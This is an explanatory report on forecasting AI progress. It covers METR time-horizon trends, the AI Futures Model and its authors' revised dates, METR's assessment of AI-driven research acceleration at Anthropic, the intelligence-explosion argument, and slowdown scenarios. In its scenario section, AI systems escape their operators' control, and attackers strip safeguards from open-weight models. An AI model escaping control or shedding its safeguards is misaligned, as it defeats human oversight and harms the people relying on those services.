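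The fitted curve also gives odd results at the top of the range. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its horizon is 9 hours instead of 12, because removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowers the real model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

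In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes far longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months. A month-long task is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week, so on this trend models would be able to finish one around the middle of 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, an online comparison of possible trends, drew three paths, one of which slowed to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. There is no sign of that slowdown yet.

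METR also added tasks that a computer cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need expert judges, and very long tasks need people who will spend weeks on each one, so each extension of the test costs more than the last.

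Forecasters can avoid some of these limits by combining benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many tests on a single scale, and a model that has mastered one test can still earn points on harder ones. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. A straight line on a chart of the index can therefore help predict the next score, but it is weak evidence that ability itself grows steadily.

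### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional American AI company, backed by forecasting models. The company automates its coding in early 2027 and then its research, and it has superintelligence by around the end of the year. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 and several co-authors expected later dates, though many readers took the title as the authors' best guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of those co-authors, suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, but adds that 2027 was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely.

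The same group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The model projects how much computing power and how many human researchers a leading company will have. It then estimates how much of the coding AI can do at each level of effective compute, and how good AI's "research taste" is, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI that can do more of this work finds better training methods sooner, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI more capable.

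This feedback is the biggest difference between the model and a trend line. The December version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the feedback brought later milestones closer together. An August 2026 update added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. The delay made the fastest outcomes less likely.

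### How the authors' forecasts moved

Until August, the updates focused on the automated coder, AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. The dates in the table are medians, except in the last row.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower bar |
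| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same | Evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April move. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

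By the summer, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some faith in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model includes other effects, and his overall median was six months earlier. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029.

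Their ranges were much wider than the medians suggest. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030. They share a model and most of the evidence, and the 40-year difference between their 90% dates comes from how seriously each takes the possibility that the model is missing something.

The November update used a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which also has to choose the experiments. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, giving even odds of reaching it before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want one and set out a plan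 for it in *AI 2040*.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

### Six methods for one date

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in six ways.

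| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
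| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The estimate based on research taste gives the later or earlier of its two dates depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The index method gives July if all of the speed-up from AI came in the past year. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, so it is not evidence that this will happen.

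The six methods agree to within about eighteen months, but most of them use information about the same company over the same few months. If that information is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. In August, three methods had similarly given almost the same date for the automated coder, which the forecasters called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but by November they had evidence of a pace that their model had treated as very unlikely.

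### What level counts as the milestone

In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder from three years to one. That change alone brings the forecast date forward by roughly six months, because a factor of three is about 1.6 doublings at four months each. Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows the right time horizon, or whether any finite one is enough. An AI might complete year-long projects that come with clear instructions and still be unable to replace a team whose instructions change every week.

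Uplift is better in this respect. The full model implies that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32, not the 20 that Kokotajlo used in the simple calculation, but using 32 delays the result by only three and a half months. The weakness of uplift is that its current value is hard to measure.

### Exponential growth or something faster

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Growth has since been faster than that trend. This could mean a single change to a faster exponential around 2024, or ongoing acceleration.

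The difference is small over the next year but enormous after that. Suppose the next doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a month about six weeks sooner than it would with steady three-month doublings. But the doubling times (3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on) add up to only 30 months, at which point the horizon would become infinite. Steady growth over the same period would give ten doublings, taking the horizon from 12 hours to about six working years. If current data cannot distinguish the two curves, they can support either forecast.

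The forecasts behind *AI 2027* favoured accelerating growth, but that curve has so far been too steep. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's curve required four hours by the end of the year. Nine months later, Anthropic's Mythos preview was almost an hour short of that. The delay is a matter of months, though, and the August assessment put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

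### Benchmarks against real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

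If the ratio stayed fixed at 33, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same trend as the benchmark only about 15 months later. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower too, and no fixed delay could correct for that. His benchmark figures are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements of these models, so some of the gap could come from the conversion.

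Extrapolated time horizons are better evidence about an automated coder than about a superhuman AI researcher, so the forecasts may well be least reliable where they most need accuracy. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would reach years or even decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. Much of an automated coder's work could consist of such tasks. A superhuman AI researcher would have to decide what is worth studying, which is closer to designing a useful test, and every model failed to do that in METR's November update.

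### Self-reported uplift

Estimates of coding uplift in 2026 differed widely. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, replacing his figure of 2 with 4 brings the automated coder forward from May 2028 to about September 2027. Using 1.2 delays it to the spring of 2029.

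Exaggeration distorts the growth rate less. If staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, its doubling time doesn't change. The survey estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and Lifland and colleagues point out that bias could explain such fast growth only if it had been growing too. That is possible, since enthusiasm for AI tools grew over the same months.

By November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. Cotra reached a similar figure, about 10, by calculating how much faster people would have to work for overall progress to double. Her estimate gives the self-reports some support, but it assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and she says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

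### Refitting a model after a surprise

The earliest date in the November table, February 2027, comes from the model that had given the new evidence a low probability. The estimate uses the model's original structure and input ranges, but excludes every simulated future without a speed-up of about 1.7x by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 meet that condition. Those runs tend to have unusual inputs, such as AI whose research taste already matches that of a median human researcher.

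Discarding runs is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model's structure is right. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs match the speed-up for the wrong reasons, and their predictions rest on those same reasons. Requiring the runs to match one more fact, a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, also made the predicted dates later, because the runs that remained had slower growth than most of those that matched only the November figure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the original error but did not reach a strong conclusion.

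The 1.7x figure is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if the speed-up from all causes were anywhere between 1.3x and 3x, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who had accepted that estimate would have had less to revise in November.

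## The argument that automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on AI speeding up its own development. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one than people could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

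AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement: AI improves the methods that produce the next AI, which then does the same. Good started from a machine that already beat everyone at everything. The modern argument starts from AI that is good at AI research, so it needs more premises to reach the same conclusion:

- AI can do AI research.
- More research effort yields better AI.
- The gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
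- No other input, such as computing power, runs short and stops the loop.
- The resulting AI exceeds people in nearly every field, not only in AI research.

If AI can do only part of the research, or if ideas get harder to find too fast, progress accelerates only for a while. If only the last premise fails, the loop produces an AI that is superhuman at AI research but unremarkable at much else.

### Can AI do AI research?

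AI already does much of the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, mostly by directing AI and reviewing what it wrote. It adds that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that AI leads, one of three regular measures it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. People still supervised the AI-led work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work AI had led.

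Sceptics doubt that AI has the judgement to choose experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from coding skill, using eight research tasks written by the authors, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

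Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

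Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is still improving at the old pace. Measured by the score at the end of a run, the best models' performance has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The gain in efficiency would matter most to a company short of chips, while final scores are more relevant to someone hoping for breakthroughs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions to look for original ideas, and found none with a component new to the research literature. But none of the human experts' submissions had a new component either, so tasks of this size may leave little room for invention.

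Real research rarely comes with an exact score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the AI, because the experts never had to work without the score.

TasteVal supplies the problem, but a research leader has to choose one. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments, rank them, and predict the outcomes. Another AI then ran the experiments, including those ranked last. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But as far as Kanke could tell, the proposal a model ranked first was no better than the one it wrote first. He also cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four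 leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

The loop can begin before AI does everything, though. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If people still choose the projects while AI does the rest, research can become much faster, until their decisions are the slowest step.

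### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is helping to produce better AI comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

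The main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), progress on benchmarks in the past year equaled that of the previous two years.

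Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had contributed substantially in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

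The obvious weakness is that the index belongs to one company. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models.

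METR relied on more than the index, but most of the key evidence is secret. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration before they saw the data.

The claim that progress sped up is well supported, since the estimate stayed above 1 in every version of the analysis. How much AI contributed is much less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about this, and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In April, Epoch AI had found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability across the field, but it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before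 answering. Human research alone could have produced better reasoning models.

The doubling also matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company is advancing twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version stated that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

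In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might have crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed it, while Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so.

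### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to progress. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step separates better methods from bigger training runs, which both add to effective compute. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, better methods would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had been contributing two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

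Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that the rate of progress rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, improving methods twice as fast would then take four times the labour.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, equivalent to every researcher fitting ten days of thinking, reading and meetings into one. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people in large teams duplicate work and delay each other.

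The answer depends on how many of these steps one accepts. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, thinks an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of research. He uses a formula in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55, and 3.5^0.55 is about 2. He does not separate training compute or allow for easy ideas running out. If he started from Cotra's figure of 3 for better methods instead of 2, the same formula would require an uplift of 7.4.

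Kwa also estimates uplift from the amount of code. If researchers once spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer programs than people do, and people may now ask for code that is barely worth having, so he puts his central estimate for the second quarter of 2026 slightly lower, at about 2.5.

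Anthropic's staff reported the roughly twelvefold uplift in informal polls, where they voted with emoji. People tend to estimate larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely.

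Models have improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a better model helped on one task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model further, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final results after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the experiment did not measure the total uplift compared with working without it. The true uplift at Anthropic could be 10, but Cotra's derivation is stronger evidence for a figure well above 2 than for one near 10.

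### The growth equation and diminishing returns

Faster research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Economists describe the contest between more research and harder ideas with an equation like this one:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the level of AI software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate of software by about 52% rather than 100%, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of software cuts its growth rate by about 29% if research effort stays the same.

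Once AI does the research, better software means more research effort. If R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes S^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table shows both cases, assuming software takes 12 months to double the first time.

| Time taken by | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
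| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

In the middle column, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Mathematically, this is an explosion, since infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years. In practice, some limit would intervene. Few people would call the acceleration sudden, since the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take 7.5 years instead of 10 at a steady pace.

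So λ being greater than β is not enough to show that superintelligence would follow quickly. If λ were 1 and β still 0.5, ten doublings would take about three years and four months. Alternatively, with the exponents in the middle column, they would take less than two years if the first doubling took three months instead of 12.

Tom Davidson, whose model provided one of the forecasts for 2027, studies the same contest using a ratio, r, equal to λ/β in this equation. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. In the table, r is 1.2 for the accelerating case and 0.83 for the other. Davidson and Daniel Eth have examined whether AI could sustain the acceleration by improving software, without more computing hardware. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict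 many years of progress in a few months, which would require a high r, a fast start, or both.

We can't tell from METR's doubled pace whether λ is greater than β. Even if β is greater, a single large increase in research effort speeds up progress, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. If the pace rose from double to triple and then quadruple without a matching rise in other inputs, that would be much better evidence that λ is greater.

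Jaffe and Sherburn think that progress on their tasks has come mainly from AI getting better at adjusting and combining known methods. Returns could diminish once those run out and further gains depend on original ideas.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Research judgement could also improve fast enough to compensate for bottlenecks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better judgement alone would sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI's judgement is improving as fast in large-scale research as on their small tasks.

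### Computing power for experiments

Researchers with AI can write a test in hours instead of days, but they still have to wait for computers to run it, as O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. Suppose research effort in the growth equation is labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, the formula behind Kwa's estimate. If AI supplies all the labour and computing power stays fixed, R grows only as S^0.55, and progress accelerates only if 0.55 × λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6, that product is 0.33, below a β of 0.5, so the accelerating case in the table becomes a slowing one.

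Even this formula lets extra labour partly make up for scarce computing. If the two were strict complements, like left and right shoes, faster researchers would not help once every chip was in use.

Computing power has not stayed fixed, however. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by itself raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6. In the example above, if computing power grew at a constant rate, software would keep improving at a constant rate. Progress could be very fast, but it would not be the explosion that Good described.

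Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model, researchers can run twice as many tests of that size. If this reduction applied to every experiment, computing power for research would in effect grow with S, and the original condition, λ greater than β, would apply again. But the reduction would not apply to ideas whose value shows only in the largest training runs. Choosing experiments better helps in a similar way, and in TasteVal it helped more than doubling the time on the chip did.

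Researchers disagree about how much computing power contributed to the speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. If Anthropic expanded its researchers' computing power in proportion to AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. An acceleration that depended on buying more chips would last only as long as the supply of chips and electricity kept up.

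Labour seems to have been scarce until recently. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. That suggests a real gain from AI, but trying far more ideas also uses far more computing time. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but the explosion in the table lasts much longer than that.

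### From AI research to everything else

The modern argument needs a reason to think that an AI's skill at research would spread to other abilities, because an AI that was superb at making training more efficient could still be a poor diplomat or head teacher. Good assumed this breadth by defining his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity. METR's doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR considers the link to wider ability uncertain.

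Supporters of the argument can reply that AI research is unusual among specialities because it produces general methods of learning. A method that needs less data helps in law and medicine as well as in programming. Automated researchers could also design the exercises that teach AI those subjects. TasteVal may be a small example of progress spreading to a skill that wasn't directly trained. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies might not have trained their models specifically to choose experiments, in which case the skill came with general improvement. But choosing experiments is close to the coding and mathematics that companies do train for.

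The reply is weakest for expertise that depends on slow feedback. A thousand automated researchers cannot find out in a week how a new school policy affects children ten years later. AI might learn enough from existing records, as human experts partly do, or from the much smaller number of new cases it sees each year. If it cannot learn enough from these, AI could become superhuman at AI research years before it met the definition of superintelligence, however fast the loop ran.

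## Scenarios in which technical progress slows

The argument for a rapid rise to superintelligence fails if AI research runs short of something it needs. Governments and think tanks have explored that possibility mostly through scenarios, which are detailed, plausible stories about possible futures. Planners use a scenario to test whether a policy would still work in that future, whereas a forecast gives the probability or date of an outcome. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful for testing policies, so the fact that someone has written one is not evidence that it will happen.

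### The UK government's five scenarios

In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which contains five scenarios that differ on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have access to the best models, how secure AI is, how much people use it, how far it replaces workers, and how well countries cooperate.

The method dates from a 2023 version, which combined two extremes for each of five uncertainties to give 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. GO-Science attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

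| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Takes off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Take-Off |

Even on the slow path, AI in 2030 is much more capable than it was in early 2026. It writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. It handles well-defined errands about as well as a competent human assistant. Skilled people remain better at open-ended work, strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements.

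In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialist data run short and current model designs reach their limits. A market correction that year wipes out many start-ups. Firms use AI widely but give it little freedom to act, partly because of public opposition and unclear legal liability, so the economy gains little. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Defences against cyberattacks generally keep up, but fake media damages trust in elections. Many young people come to depend on AI companions.

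In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the chip supply. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and these nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones. Productivity rises considerably, but so do layoffs. Criminals remove the models' safeguards and use them for hacking campaigns that last weeks. Some AI systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages.

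The timing of both scenarios already looks doubtful. On the slow path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days, but by November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take about a working week. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2028, it would exceed two years of work. Progress on software tasks would have to stall almost immediately to stop at the level GO-Science describes. GO-Science's description of open-ended work could still prove right.

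### The Plateau scenario

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, offers a more pessimistic story about the technology. The Plateau scenario in CFG's *The future of AI* rests on four assumptions:

- More computing power adds little once models have used up the internet's high-quality data, and synthetic data, which AI generates, does not fill the gap.
- Agents keep failing at long tasks with many steps.
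- Businesses take years to fit AI into complex work.
- Investors stop paying for ever-larger data centres.

In the story, progress flattens by late 2026, and a fictional leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash, but useful products keep spreading. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar open-weight model, and hackers remove its safeguards. The harm in the second ending follows a new jump in ability, so it is not really a plateau.

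It is now late 2026, and agents can complete week-long software tasks, which contradicts the assumption about agents, at least for work with clear instructions. The assumption about businesses has been more accurate, since most firms still do not use AI.

### Computing power and chips

Leading AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably still hold less than half of it. Once they hold most of it, the growth of their computing power will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

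*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that the length of task AI can complete has grown in step with computing power, and that this growth would slow if growth in computing power slowed. If this is right, halving the growth rate of computing power would lengthen a doubling time for task length from 3.6 months to 7.2 months. However, the model assumes that better algorithms result from spending on computing, so it rules out the possibility that automated researchers could keep progress going without more chips.

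The strongest reply comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. CFG had expected the largest public models to need well over 10^27 training operations by mid-2026 and still make basic errors. The comparison is inexact because, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out, "most" doesn't rule out that the biggest Claude models used more.

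Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating data. A chip shortage could therefore slow the search for better algorithms even if each finished model needed few chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* calculates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of ten times less, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

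Some technical progress may depend on growing computing power. One experiment that Epoch AI describes compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work this way, they will bring smaller gains once training runs stop growing.

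Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growing training runs to inflate the figures much. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in a recent year when training compute hardly grew. That suggests a chip shortage would slow progress without stopping it.

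### Energy

Data centres need power stations and grid connections, which can take years to build. GO-Science warns that energy could become a significant constraint in many futures, but does not estimate when. In its Augmented Growth scenario, energy limits the use of AI more than its development. Technical progress continues, but demand for AI outstrips the grid and the supply of data centres, so organisations have to choose where to use it.

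Better algorithms also save energy, since a model that takes a sixth of the operations to train uses roughly a sixth of the electricity on the same chips. But companies may use the saved electricity to run more experiments and serve more users. Energy could plausibly limit progress, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that chips could.

### Training data

Language models first learn by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. According to GO-Science, the datasets for leading models have grown by a factor of 2.7 each year, and developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030. After that, larger models would have little new text to learn from.

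Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so if useful data ran short, the loss should stop falling. Anthropic's loss has recently fallen faster. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports Kaplan's published figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024 and was still 0.279 in February 2025. It was 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

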